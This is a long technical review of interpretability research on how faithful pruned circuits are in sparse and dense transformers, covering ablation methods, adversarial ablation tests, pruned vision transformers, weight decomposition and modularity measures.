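Gao and colleagues deleted nodes by mean ablation, but Drori mostly used zero ablation instead because it usually gave much smaller circuits.

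### A circuit for a task the model cannot do

Drori then replaced the pronoun task with a meaningless one, in which the target word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. For example, the correct continuation of "when rita went to the woods," was another "when". The search did not change any of the model's weights, but it still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to giving the target word a probability of about 95%. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

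Drori found it somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed more nodes, but 30 is still very few. The circuit presumably uses the full model's ability to tell male names from female ones. Pruning added the step from gender to "is" or "when", which the full model lacks.

Deleting nodes can create a behaviour because parts of a network often cancel one another. Suppose that after a female name, one node raises the score of "when" by 3 and another lowers it by 3. The two have no combined effect in the full model, but deleting the second leaves a strong preference for "when". The search also has many possible circuits to choose from. There are about $10^{57}$ ways to choose 30 nodes from 1,000, and Drori's models have more than 1,000 nodes.

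Drori had reason to expect this, because earlier researchers had used similar methods to find subnetworks that did well on vision tasks inside networks with random weights. One commenter objected that a screw's shape still tells us about its purpose, even though anyone who searches through enough randomly shaped pieces of metal will eventually find a usable screw. The objection is fair, and a circuit found by search can be genuine, but the search result alone doesn't show whether the model was using that circuit for the task.

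### Missing attention and changed meanings

Even on the real pronoun task, one circuit leaves out an important step. All its attention nodes belong to a single head, which in the full model attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit has no query or key nodes, so it attends equally to every token. It still works because its value nodes respond strongly to names and very weakly to other words, so their average over the whole prompt reveals the name's gender.

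The circuit would mislead someone who used it to predict the full model's behavior. It averages evenly over the prompt, and an even average weakens as the text gets longer, as it did in Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit. That person would expect the full model to lose track of the name in long prompts, but the full model attends mainly to the name.

Drori also compared the activations of individual nodes before and after pruning:

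| Node | In the circuit | In the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, node 1651 (indirect object) | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| Layer 1, node 244 (indirect object) | At the last token, its sign gives the first name's gender | At the last token, it does not depend on the first name |
| Layer 1, node 1455 (question marks) | Negative on questions, near zero elsewhere | At the last token, it does not predict whether the sentence is a question |

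The weights into these nodes are the same in both columns, but the activations differ because pruning removed some of the nodes they depend on. The change to node 1651 is the mildest. If its activation is near zero for the other gender in each case, it is still higher for male names than for female ones, and pruning only shifted its activations. The other two nodes cannot play the same role in the full model, because their activations lack the information at the token where the circuit uses it.

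A description of a node should therefore be based on its activations in the full model. Gao and colleagues checked a channel of their quotation circuit on ordinary code, and they used the bracket circuit to predict errors that the unpruned model then made. Drori's results don't undermine that evidence, but they show that a circuit without such checks can look just as convincing.

### Two rules that agree on the pruning data

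The correct rule for the indirect-object task is to choose the pronoun that matches the first name. But Drori pruned using only prompts in which the two names had opposite genders, and on those prompts, choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name works equally well. For "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", both rules give "him". If the names are Mia and Rita, the correct rule gives "her" and the other gives "him".

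Drori ran the search 100 times on one sparse model, varying the random starting point and the order of the data, and kept the 77 runs with a loss below 0.15. On same-gender prompts, many of these circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero, as the wrong rule would. The full model gave the right pronoun a mean probability of 0.81 on these prompts, compared with 0.89 on opposite-gender prompts, so the model cannot have relied mainly on the wrong rule.

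Including same-gender prompts in the pruning data would probably fix this case. But the researcher would have to think of the second rule beforehand, and a more complicated task could have many such rules. The circuits also varied between runs, so someone who pruned the model only once might have found either kind and had no sign that the other existed.

A circuit for the wrong rule could still be a real part of the model that other parts normally outweigh. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that language models contain many different circuits for the same task. They searched GPT-2 for circuits that solve the original version of the indirect-object task, in which the model chooses between two names. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. Both circuits chose the right name every time. They had 1,158 and 1,289 connections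 between attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and shared only 96, or 4.1% of the distinct connections across the two.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit is only one of many valid mechanisms for a task, but one of their results raises doubt about whether the second circuit is valid. Deleting the first circuit leaves 93% of the second one's connections in place, along with the rest of the model, but accuracy falls to 46%, about the same as guessing. Either the few shared connections are essential, or the second circuit works only when much of the rest of the model is missing. In the latter case, it would poorly describe what the intact model does.

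### How normalization amplifies a small circuit

Drori identified one way in which a few nodes can do the work of many. Transformers contain layer normalization, a step that rescales the running totals to a standard size before a block, or the final readout, uses them. In the simplest form, leaving out learned constants, it divides each channel $x_i$ by the typical size of all $d$ channels:

$$\hat x_i = \frac{x_i}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2}$$

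Suppose that 20 nodes each add 1 to a channel that favours "she", and that the typical size $s$ in the full model is 10. After normalization, the signal is $20/10 = 2$. If pruning keeps only two of these nodes and removes so much else that $s$ falls to 1, the signal is still $2/1 = 2$.

Drori found that the running totals before the final normalization were smaller in pruned models. To remove the effect, Drori ran the full model on each batch of text, saved every value of $s$, and used those values in the pruned model. In the example, $s$ would stay at 10 and the two nodes would produce a signal of only 0.2. With $s$ frozen, the circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

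But freezing did not reliably make the circuits more faithful. With freezing, they did better on same-gender prompts in the model with 3,072 channels, but Drori was surprised to find that they did worse in the model with 1,024. Luck may partly explain this, because Drori tuned the search once for each model and task and used those settings for all 100 runs. Drori still thinks freezing is the right choice in principle, but not a sufficient fix.

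Freezing would also leave in place the rescaling of each circuit's final scores, a second amplifier that can turn a weak preference for the right answer into a confident one.

### Why deleting everything at once is a lenient test

Gao and colleagues had already written that mean ablation "is not a perfect measure of faithfulness". They compared it with causal scrubbing, a stricter test with two requirements. First, swapping two values of a node that an explanation treats as having the same meaning should not hurt the model's performance. Second, if the explanation treats a node as irrelevant, replacing its activation with its value on any other training text should not hurt performance. Their circuits did not fully meet this standard, and in early experiments the second requirement alone was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

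They nevertheless argued that mean ablation was unlikely to make models look more interpretable than they are, because unusual activations should hurt performance much more often than they help. This is plausible for nodes deleted at random, but the search chooses which nodes to delete and can select for the rare combinations that help. Drori's nonsense circuit shows that such combinations exist, at least under zero ablation.

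Their other safeguard was to delete the circuit and confirm that the rest of the model fails. This shows that the circuit contains something the model needs, but not that it contains everything the model needs. The pronoun circuit without an attention pattern could well pass this test, since the full model presumably also needs the nodes that read the name.

Drori's choice of zero ablation makes the comparison with Gao and colleagues less direct. Drori acknowledges that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, although they would have had about 100 nodes even for matching a pronoun to a name. One commenter was surprised that zero ablation gave smaller circuits, having generally found the opposite. Drori's models were also much smaller, with two layers instead of eight, and were trained on stories instead of code. The results show how this kind of pruning can go wrong, but they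 don't establish how often it did in the original work.

Researchers already knew from circuits in dense models that results depend on the ablation method. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024) re-examined three published circuits and found that their measured faithfulness depended heavily on details of the experiment. Two of them, including the original indirect-object circuit, were much less faithful than reported when tested more precisely. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) argues that zero and mean ablation can both produce circuits that compensate for the damage instead of showing how the model normally works. It instead replaces activations with those from an altered prompt, for example one with the pronouns swapped. But Gao and colleagues rejected this method because it misses anything the two prompts have in common.

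### Putting some of the deleted parts back

A commenter on Drori's post, who had seen similar problems in other work, proposed testing circuits with random or adversarial ablations. The researcher still chooses which nodes to keep. Each remaining node $i$ then gets a number $m_i$ between 0 and 1, where 0 deletes it and 1 restores it completely. If $L(m)$ is the loss for one choice of all these numbers, the tests are

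$$\text{ordinary: } L(0), \qquad \text{random: } \operatorname*{average}_{m}\,L(m), \qquad \text{adversarial: } \max_{m}\,L(m)$$

The ordinary test checks only the case where every other node is deleted. The random test samples many cases, and the adversarial test uses gradient ascent to search for the worst case.

A circuit can pass the ordinary test because the effects of the deleted nodes cancel out. Suppose one deleted node raises the score of the right answer by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Deleting both leaves the score unchanged, so both appear irrelevant. The adversarial test would restore only the second, and the score would fall by 5. To pass this test, the circuit has to include at least one of these nodes, and perhaps both.

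The adversarial test includes the case where every node is restored, which is the full model. The full model doesn't do the nonsense task, so the nonsense circuit must fail the test. The commenter adds that these tests make it unnecessary to freeze layer normalization, presumably because many of the cases leave the running totals close to their usual size.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, show how much difference this can make. They trained a dense language model with four layers and split its weight matrices into about 10,000 active parts, each of which reads one pattern of activations and writes another. For the prompt "The princess lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They then searched for the parts responsible, using each kind of ablation during the search:

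| Ablation used in the search | Parts kept | "her", others deleted | "her", random test | "her", adversarial test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Random | 14 | – | – | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six-part circuit has a clear explanation. One path carries femaleness from "princess" to the next word, and another detects the verb "lost" and raises the scores of pronouns. The circuit also works for "The lady lost". Its parts are among the most important in the 150-part circuit, so the explanation describes some of the model's real computation. But it leaves out most of that computation, including whatever normally suppresses other possible words. Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to explain all 150 parts.

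The six-part circuit was also more confident than the full model, at 0.895 compared with 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues treat such improvements as another sign of unfaithfulness. A circuit meant to describe a model should match the model's confidence as well as its top answer, but a search that rewards only correct answers favours circuits that outperform the model.

The circuit for closing an angle bracket showed a similar gap, with 14 parts under the ordinary test and 158 under the adversarial one. Removing the relevant attention outputs in layer 1 from the full model lowered the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing the same outputs from the 158-part circuit, with everything outside it deleted, left the probability at about 1. The ordinary test was therefore misleading in this case, because it made a step that the model depends on look unnecessary.

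The adversarial test can also be too strict. Even unused parts of a network have small random effects, and a strong enough search can combine these until they change the output. The commenter's group therefore requires the search to use one set of deletions for a whole batch of text, so it can't exploit the noise on each prompt separately. Bushnaq and colleagues have no general answer to how much robustness to require, but they suggest a circuit should at least survive the ablations people are likely to perform in practice. Their 150-part circuit fell below the full model's probability after only four steps of adversarial search, so it is incomplete too.

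### What happens to the case for sparse weights

Drori stresses that the results show a flaw in the pruning algorithm and do not settle whether training with sparse weights is a good idea. The best evidence on that question comes from the single-weight tests in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, where Drori's sparse model did much better than the dense one. The two sparse models in that paper also had more weights with large effects, and about a quarter of those weights had a reliable short description. These tests did not use pruned circuits, so the pruning algorithm cannot have produced the difference between the sparse and dense models.

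It is less clear whether the sixteenfold difference in circuit size would survive a stricter test. When Bushnaq and colleagues added adversarial ablations, their circuits grew 11-fold and 25-fold, but they studied a dense model. If circuits in sparse and dense models grew by the same factor, the ratio would stay at sixteen. It might even increase, because each node in a sparse model has fewer connections through which a restored part could interfere. Or it might shrink, if the search had exploited the sparse models more than the dense ones. Drori proposes finding a good measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning method to satisfy it, and then repeating the comparison.

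Another approach is to retrain the model so that its circuit is smaller. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) does this for four behaviours in eight models. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the resulting circuit was smaller than the one a standard method found in the original model at similar accuracy, by a factor of 8.1 on average. With the weights frozen, the same search did worse than the standard method in 29 of the 32, so the improvement came from changing the model. The smaller circuits make it practical to delete every pair of parts, or even every subset, which would catch some cancellations that a single deletion misses. But a circuit in the retrained model may not describe the original, and the paper tests that separately.

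Pressure for few parts can also distort explanations that don't rely on this kind of pruning. Attribution graphs show how much each part of a model influences the others on a given prompt. Drori expected them to be more faithful, because the methods that prune them don't directly optimize the model's predictions, but wanted someone to check. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines a tool for building these graphs. The tool replaces parts of a model with simpler substitutes. In a toy model whose true circuit was known, it could turn a chain of several steps into a sum of one-step shortcuts with the same output. Common sparsity penalties encouraged this because they can be lower for the shortcuts than for the real chain. In real language models, two versions of the tool sometimes produced sharply different explanations of the same behaviour, though this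 evidence is still preliminary.

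## Pruned vision transformers: more modular weights, no simpler decisions

Gao and colleagues got much smaller circuits by training with sparse weights, but this takes far more computation than ordinary training. Pruning produces a sparse network with less computation, by deleting the weights that seem to matter least from an already trained network. If pruning also made circuits smaller, simpler models would require almost no extra computation. Researchers have looked for such a benefit in image classifiers since 2019. The wiring of pruned networks often separates into clearer groups, but there is little evidence that their units or decisions become easier to understand.

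### How cleanly a network can be cut

Filan, Hod and colleagues (2020), in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, trained small image classifiers with four hidden layers of 256 units. During the second half of training, they gradually set 90% of the weights to zero. They then measured how well each network divides into groups, using the normalized cut:

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

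Here $k$ is the number of groups, and $W(X_i,\bar X_i)$ is the total absolute weight of the connections between group $X_i$ and the rest of the network. $\text{vol}(X_i)$ sums the absolute weights attached to each unit in the group, so it counts a weight inside the group twice, once at each end. Each fraction is therefore the share of a group's connection weight that leaves the group. If the absolute weights inside a group sum to 30 and those leaving it sum to 40, the share is $40/(60+40) = 0.4$. Dividing the n-cut by $k$ gives the average share, and a lower average means the groups are better separated.

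Filan and colleagues compared each network with 320 copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer, because any very sparse network is easy to divide. With each network divided into four groups, all ten networks trained on small pictures of clothing had a lower cut than all their shuffled copies, as did seven of the ten trained on handwritten digits. Of the ten trained on CIFAR-10, only one had a lower cut than all its copies, and five had a higher cut than all of theirs.

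Even the reliable differences were small. The digit networks had an average cut of 2.00, compared with 2.04 for the copies, so in both cases about half of a group's connection weight went outside the group. Filan and colleagues described the networks as "still rather monolithic" and acknowledged learning almost nothing about what the modules do.

*Clusterability in Neural Networks*, which replaced this paper in 2021, tested more kinds of network. Pruning did not make small convolutional networks, which slide the same filters across an image, more clusterable than their shuffled copies. Large unpruned networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, had a lower cut than at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies.

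Networks were also trained on 3,000 images of random noise with random labels. The ten trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off units during training, memorized the labels. With twelve groups, their average cut after pruning was 8.75, compared with 9.15 for shuffled copies (lower means more clusterable). For networks trained on real digits, the figures were 8.88 and 9.18. The wiring was therefore about as clusterable as with digits, even though random noise contains no categories for a person to name. With 60,000 noise images, too many to memorize, the networks were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies. Clusters therefore seem to come from learning, but what the network learns doesn't have to be meaningful.

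In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) compared such clusters with random groups of the same size from the same layer. Unusually many clusters were important for accuracy, although clusters were not always more important on average than the random groups. The units in a cluster also tended to respond to the same image features, but they were no more consistent than random groups in the class labels they responded to.

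### Units that still match concepts

Pruning could make a network easier to interpret by removing unnecessary weights, or harder by forcing it to compress several concepts together. Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, found neither effect in ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, until they pruned enough to lower accuracy.

Researchers studied 2,048 units in a neural network's later layers. For each unit, they marked the parts of many images where it was most active and compared these with regions that people had labelled with colours, textures, objects and scenes. A unit matched a concept if the overlap was more than 5% of the area the two regions covered together, a low threshold. They then deleted a fifth of the remaining weights at a time. After each round, they reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training and retrained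 the network.

The number of units that matched a concept stayed about the same until only 16.8% of the weights remained, then declined along with accuracy. Even with 89% of the weights gone, nearly 80% of the units that had originally matched a concept still matched one, and about 70% of those still matched the same concept. So most of the original weights were unnecessary for these units, but removing them did not produce more units that match concepts.

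*Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability* (von Rad and Seuffert, 2024) studied another convolutional network, GoogLeNet. It scored each unit by whether the images that activate it look alike, and found a correlation of only 0.092 between this score and the share of weights removed. But networks that classified 0.1% of photographs correctly, no better than guessing, could also score highly. The score can show that a unit's behaviour is predictable, but not that the network uses the unit to make good decisions.

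Light pruning has looked more helpful in studies of attribution maps, which mark the pixels that most influenced a decision. *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2025) compared such maps with outlines of the objects in each photograph. Two convolutional networks had "sweet spots", at 15% and 25.8% sparsity, where accuracy and the maps both improved, but ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, had none.

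Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* that removing 10–30% of a small convolutional network's weights made its maps more focused. With heavier pruning, the patterns they extracted for "parachute" increasingly mixed parachutes with water, text and unrelated textures. Both teams retrained their networks after pruning but compared them only with the originals, so retraining could account for some of the changes.

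### Five levels and a control

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) added the missing control and examined whole decisions as well as units. Zhang mainly studied DeiT-III, a vision transformer, which divides a photograph into small patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. Zhang mostly pruned it with Wanda, a method that deletes a weight if its size multiplied by the typical size of its input is small. Zhang then trained the pruned model for two more passes through ImageNet, holding the deleted weights at zero.

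This finetuning restored much of the accuracy, which was 83.7% before pruning and, after finetuning, 80.4% at 70% sparsity and 61.5% at 90%. Because finetuning alone can change a model, Zhang also gave an unpruned copy the same finetuning. Its accuracy fell to 81.6%, while its average confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.89.

Zhang compared the models at five levels: their weights, single units, features from sparse autoencoders, circuits for individual classes, and attribution maps. These are the results for all but the circuits:

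| Measure (higher is better) | Dense | Dense, finetuned | 70% sparse, finetuned | 90% sparse, finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity gap of the weights | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| How well units separate classes | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |
| How well autoencoder features separate classes | 0.687 | 0.673 | 0.661 | – |
| Attribution maps' advantage over random pixels | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

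The modularity gap is the average n-cut of shuffled copies minus the n-cut of the real weights, with each feed-forward block divided into twelve groups. Compared with the dense model, the gap doubled at 70% sparsity and nearly quadrupled at 90%. Divided by twelve, the gap means that the average share of weight leaving a group was about 2 percentage points below chance in the dense model, 4.5 points below at 70% sparsity and 9 points below at 90%.

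Most of the increase at 70% came from which weights the pruning removed. When Zhang shuffled only the surviving weights and left the zeros in place, the gap was 0.33 instead of 0.54. Small groups may also have contributed, because the n-cut counts every group equally regardless of size. Groups containing less than 1% of a block's units made up 20% of the groups in the dense model and about 40% in the pruned ones.

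Measuring pruning's effect on the unit scores requires a control that was finetuned but not pruned. A score of 0.5 means that a unit's activation is useless for telling a class from other images, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. The original model's units scored 0.853. Finetuning alone lowered this to 0.773, while the 70%-sparse model scored 0.791, so pruning recovered a little of the loss. This small benefit did not extend to DeiT-B, a second vision transformer, where pruning made the units worse than finetuning alone did.

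The usual test of attribution maps was misleading. Zhang deleted pixels in the order the map ranked them and averaged the probability of the predicted class during the deletion. A low average normally indicates a good map, because it suggests the most important pixels were deleted first. The average was 0.216 for the dense model and 0.084 for the 90%-sparse one, but when Zhang deleted pixels in random order, the averages were 0.394 and 0.093. The sparse model's predicted probability fell almost regardless of which pixels were missing. Suwal and colleagues also judged maps partly by how fast accuracy dropped as they removed pixels, so similar fragility may have made some of their pruned networks' maps look better.

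### Circuits for 100 classes

The circuits are the most direct test of whether decisions became simpler. Zhang looked for circuits for 100 classes. The "American alligator" circuit, for example, is a set of nodes, drawn from the model's 74,160, that can reproduce the full model's yes-or-no decision about alligators when all the other nodes are mean-ablated.

The search resembles Gao and colleagues' method, with two changes that address Drori's objections. It scores a circuit on how well it matches the model's decisions, including mistakes, and it prevents layer normalization from amplifying the few nodes that remain. Zhang confirmed that matching the model's decisions was necessary: when the search used labels instead, it could find circuits that output the target class for images of an unrelated class, with 92.9% accuracy on new images.

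A circuit can also be small because it is a poor copy of the model. Zhang therefore compared circuits at matched fidelity, using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of images on which the circuit and the model agree, and $p_{\text{chance}}$ is the agreement expected if each gave the same number of yeses to randomly chosen images. Suppose each labels half of the images "alligator" and they agree on 85% of all images. Then $\kappa = (0.85-0.5)/0.5 = 0.7$. If the model labels only 5% of images "alligator", a circuit that never uses that label agrees with it on 95%, but its $\kappa$ is 0. Correcting for chance matters because heavily pruned models rarely recognize some classes.

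For each class, Zhang took the least faithful circuit among the models as the standard and trimmed the others until they were about equally faithful. The dense model's alligator circuit started with a $\kappa$ of 0.72 and 16.7% of the nodes. The lowest $\kappa$ in any model was 0.68, so Zhang trimmed the dense circuit to 15.8% of the nodes. Some of the pruned models had recovered by finetuning on labels, and others by learning to imitate the dense model's predictions:

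| Model | Average circuit, share of nodes | Classes with a smaller circuit than in the dense model | Shared core as a fraction of circuit size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 15.0% | – | 0.177 |
| 70% sparse, imitation | 15.6% | 30 of 100 | 0.181 |
| 70% sparse, labels | 15.8% | 31 of 100 | 0.184 |
| 90% sparse, imitation | 15.9% | 35 of 100 | 0.196 |
| 90% sparse, labels | 15.8% | 32 of 100 | 0.197 |

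On average, pruning made the circuits slightly larger. In a separate comparison, finetuning alone enlarged them by 0.24 percentage points, and pruning to 70% added another 0.58. Deleting the smallest weights enlarged the circuits by 2.12 points in total, more than Wanda did.

Pruning didn't make the class circuits more separate either. In the dense model, 2.66% of all nodes appear in at least 90% of the class circuits, about 14 times as many as random circuits of the same sizes would share. Relative to circuit size, this shared core changed little at 70% sparsity and was about 11% larger at 90% sparsity. Related classes, such as two kinds of bird, had slightly more similar circuits than unrelated ones, and pruning didn't change this.

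Even the dense model's circuits are far too large to read. They contain 15 percent of its nodes, or about 11,000, compared with 12 in Gao and colleagues' quotation circuit. Zhang's results therefore show how much of the model a decision uses and how much the decisions share, but not what any of the nodes mean.

### Fewer weights, just as many nodes

The pruned models' circuits look simpler if we count weights instead of nodes. At 70% sparsity, they contain about a third as many weights as the dense model's circuits, and at 90% about a ninth as many. A researcher who reported only those numbers could conclude that pruning had greatly simplified the model's decisions.

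When pruning removes weights throughout a model, a circuit loses weights even if its nodes stay the same. The dense circuits contain 22.8% of the model's weights. At 70% sparsity, the circuits contain 24.2% of the surviving weights, or $0.242 \times 30\% = 7.3\%$ of the original number. At 90% sparsity, they contain 24.9% of the surviving weights, or 2.5% of the original number. The circuits therefore have about 3 and 9 times fewer weights than the dense ones, entirely because the model has fewer weights in total. Their share of the remaining weights rose slightly.

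Pruning still helps somewhat, because it leaves fewer connections to trace. But explaining a decision requires describing just as many nodes as before, and just as many of them also contribute to decisions about other classes.

### Putting the deleted weights back

A circuit's size matters little unless the circuit plays a part in how the model works. To check whether it does, Zhang pruned the dense model to 70% sparsity in one step, without finetuning, so that all the damage came from the missing weights. For each class, Zhang then restored some of the deleted weights to their original values and measured how much of the drop in the correct class's log-probability this reversed.

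Restoring the removed weights inside each class's own dense circuit undid 93% of the damage, summed over the 100 classes. On average, this took 3.6% of the weights in the model's blocks. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits, from random sets of nodes, or from outside the circuit but with similar Wanda rankings undid at most 42%. For example, accuracy on alligators had fallen from 92% to 48%, and restoring the alligator circuit's weights brought it back to 92%.

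Zhang also checked how often the pruned model wrongly assigned a class to images of other classes. Some weights chosen by their estimated effect on a class made the model do this for most such images. Restoring the class's own circuit raised the rate of these errors by only 0.1 percentage points.

This is good evidence that the dense circuits contain weights their classes depend on. Classes with larger circuits also tended to lose more accuracy at 90% sparsity, with correlations of about 0.4. But the circuits are not unique. Two searches could produce circuits of similar size that shared only 65% of their combined nodes, so Zhang compared circuit sizes across models rather than the circuits' exact members. Zhang ran the restoration test only on circuits from the dense models.

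### How much the search affects the result

The comparison of circuit sizes is sensitive to details of the method. On the same 20 classes, the circuits of one 90%-sparse model were 6.1 percentage points larger than the dense model's when the search saw all the images of a class before any others, but only 1.5 points larger when the images were shuffled. When Zhang allowed layer normalization to amplify the remaining nodes, the 90%-sparse circuits looked 2.3 points smaller, although that difference was not statistically reliable.

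The test may also be biased against pruned models because they are more fragile. Replacing a random 10% of nodes with their averages left the dense model with 76% of its accuracy, the 70%-sparse models with about half, and the 90%-sparse models with almost none. Testing a circuit involves replacing many more nodes, so a fragile model may need a larger circuit just to stay accurate when the other nodes are replaced.

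Zhang therefore repeated the comparison on 20 classes, replacing each node's activation with its activation on other images instead of its average. The circuits of one 70%-sparse model were still 1.1 points larger than the dense model's, but those of a 90%-sparse model were about the same size. A stronger penalty on nodes halved the dense model's circuits to 7.5% of the model, but the pruned models' circuits were still larger. Pruning did not reliably shrink circuits in any version of the test, so the evidence that it fails to shrink them is stronger than the evidence that it enlarges them.

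The study covers only two related vision transformers, both trained on labelled ImageNet photographs, and one kind of pruning, which deletes individual weights. Zhang chose the 100 classes by hand and used only 20 of them for the second model. The margins of error reflect the choice of classes and don't include variation between finetuning runs.

### Does sparsity have to come first?

Zhang notes that neither pruning method rewards a model for organizing itself by class. But Gao and colleagues' training rule doesn't either. Zhang hypothesizes that timing makes the difference, because a model that trains with few weights can organize its computation around them, whereas pruning removes weights from a computation that developed without that limit.

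Zhang's models had little opportunity to reorganize during two passes of gentle finetuning. Frankle and Bau's networks had much more, because they were retrained almost from the beginning after each round of pruning, but they still did not gain units that match concepts. This counts somewhat against the hypothesis, but units can stay the same while circuits shrink, and Frankle and Bau did not look for circuits. Zhang proposes testing the hypothesis directly by training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from scratch.

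A third approach is to rewrite a dense model's weights in terms of new units. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximated a dense weight matrix $W$ by the product of two sparse matrices, $A$ and $B$:

$$hW \approx hAB = \sum_i z_i B_i, \qquad z_i = hA_i$$

Here $h$ is the layer's input, $A_i$ is a column of $A$ and $B_i$ is a row of $B$. Each $z_i$ acts as a new unit between the layer's input and output. It depends only on the inputs where $A_i$ is nonzero and affects only the outputs where $B_i$ is nonzero. This method creates new units, whereas pruning only removes connections between the original ones.

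Yan and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 and on several Qwen language models with up to 27 billion parameters. They first replaced one matrix at a time and compared the result with two methods that train a substitute for the original computation. At equal prediction loss, circuits made from the new units needed fewer connections and fewer units to perform a task. Dense training therefore doesn't rule out smaller circuits. Some of the simplicity may already be present in a dense model, but hard to see because it is spread across the original units.

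Yan and colleagues also tried splitting a matrix into two dense factors, and the resulting circuits needed more connections. They conclude that the sparsity of the factors matters, not just the splitting. But every unit in their dense factors has 3,840 connections regardless of what it does, so counting connections favours sparse factors for the same reason that counting weights favoured Zhang's pruned circuits. The comparison with the trained substitutes is more convincing because the number of units fell too.

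When they replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2, the errors accumulated and the loss was 3.90. Adjusting the nonzero values on 16 million tokens, with the zeros kept in place, reduced it to 3.44. A model they trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45 after 2.9 billion tokens. The two models' circuits were similar in size on two tasks. On the other two, the circuits in the model trained from scratch were not necessary, since removing them did little or no harm. But only about 68% of that model's weights were zero, compared with 99.9% in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, so this was not a strong test of training with sparse weights.

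Yan and colleagues did less to establish what the new units mean. For a task that involves choosing a larger number, they looked at the passages of ordinary text that most activated each of six highly ranked units. Four units seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements, and the other two to syntax or names. These labels come from 20 passages per unit, and Yan and colleagues caution against assuming that every unit is independent or has a single meaning.

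## Functions that separate without showing in the wiring

In most of the cases so far, researchers made the wiring sparse or modular and then checked whether the functions separated. But a network can also keep two functions apart when all its units contribute to both, and then no grouping of the units will reveal the separation. Saha, Bergen and Khosla found recurrent networks like this in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*.

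### One computation, two wirings

Suppose a small network receives two numbers, $a$ and $b$. Task A is to output $a$, and task B is to output $b$. The simplest network gives each number its own unit. Its four connections form two separate chains, so $Q$ is 0.5, the maximum for two groups.

A second network stores a mixture in each unit, and its outputs undo the mixing:

$$u_1 = 0.8a - 0.6b, \qquad u_2 = 0.6a + 0.8b$$

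$$a = 0.8u_1 + 0.6u_2, \qquad b = -0.6u_1 + 0.8u_2$$

Every input now connects to both units, and both units connect to every output. With the same grouping as before, half of the eight connections run between groups and $Q$ is 0. If $a$ is 5 and $b$ is 10, ablation has these effects:

| Part removed | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | Output for task A | Output for task B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | 11 | 5 | 10 |
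| Unit 1 | 0 | 11 | 6.6 | 8.8 |
| Unit 2 | −2 | 0 | −1.6 | 1.2 |
| The direction that carries $a$ | −6 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| The direction that carries $b$ | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0 |

Removing either unit spoils both answers, but removing a direction, which means changing both units in a fixed proportion, spoils only one. The two functions are as separate as in the first network. They have only been rotated by about 37 degrees relative to the units. (Superposition plays no part here, since there are as many units as numbers to store.)

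The two networks are exactly equivalent only because their units pass on sums unchanged. Real units apply a nonlinear function to each sum separately, so rotating a layer usually changes what the network computes. The choice of function can therefore affect whether training lines up the network's tasks with its units.

### Damage in both directions

To test whether two functions are separate, neuroscientists look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one brain region impairs only the first function and damage to another region impairs only the second. Finding just one of these impairments is weaker evidence, because the impaired function may be more fragile than the other.

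Saha and colleagues apply this test to directions by multiplying a layer's activations $h$ by a matrix $T$ and splitting the result into a block for task A, a block for task B and a remainder. They compare three kinds of matrix. A permutation only reorders the units, so each block is a set of whole units. An orthogonal matrix rotates the activations. A general invertible matrix can also stretch and shear them, within a limit. Shearing matters when two functions lie along directions that are not at right angles. If unit 1 held $a + 0.6b$ and unit 2 held $0.8b$, where $a$ serves task A and $b$ serves task B, no rotation would separate the tasks, but a general invertible matrix would.

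They leave the network's weights fixed and train $T$ so that a simple readout can perform each task from its own block. Then they run the network and, at every time step, apply $T$, set one block to zero, convert back to ordinary activations and let the network continue. The dissociation score is

$$D = \max\big(0,\ \min(S_A, S_B) - \max(C_A, C_B)\big)$$

where $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the drops in accuracy on each task when its own block is removed, and $C_A$ and $C_B$ are the drops when the other task's block is removed.

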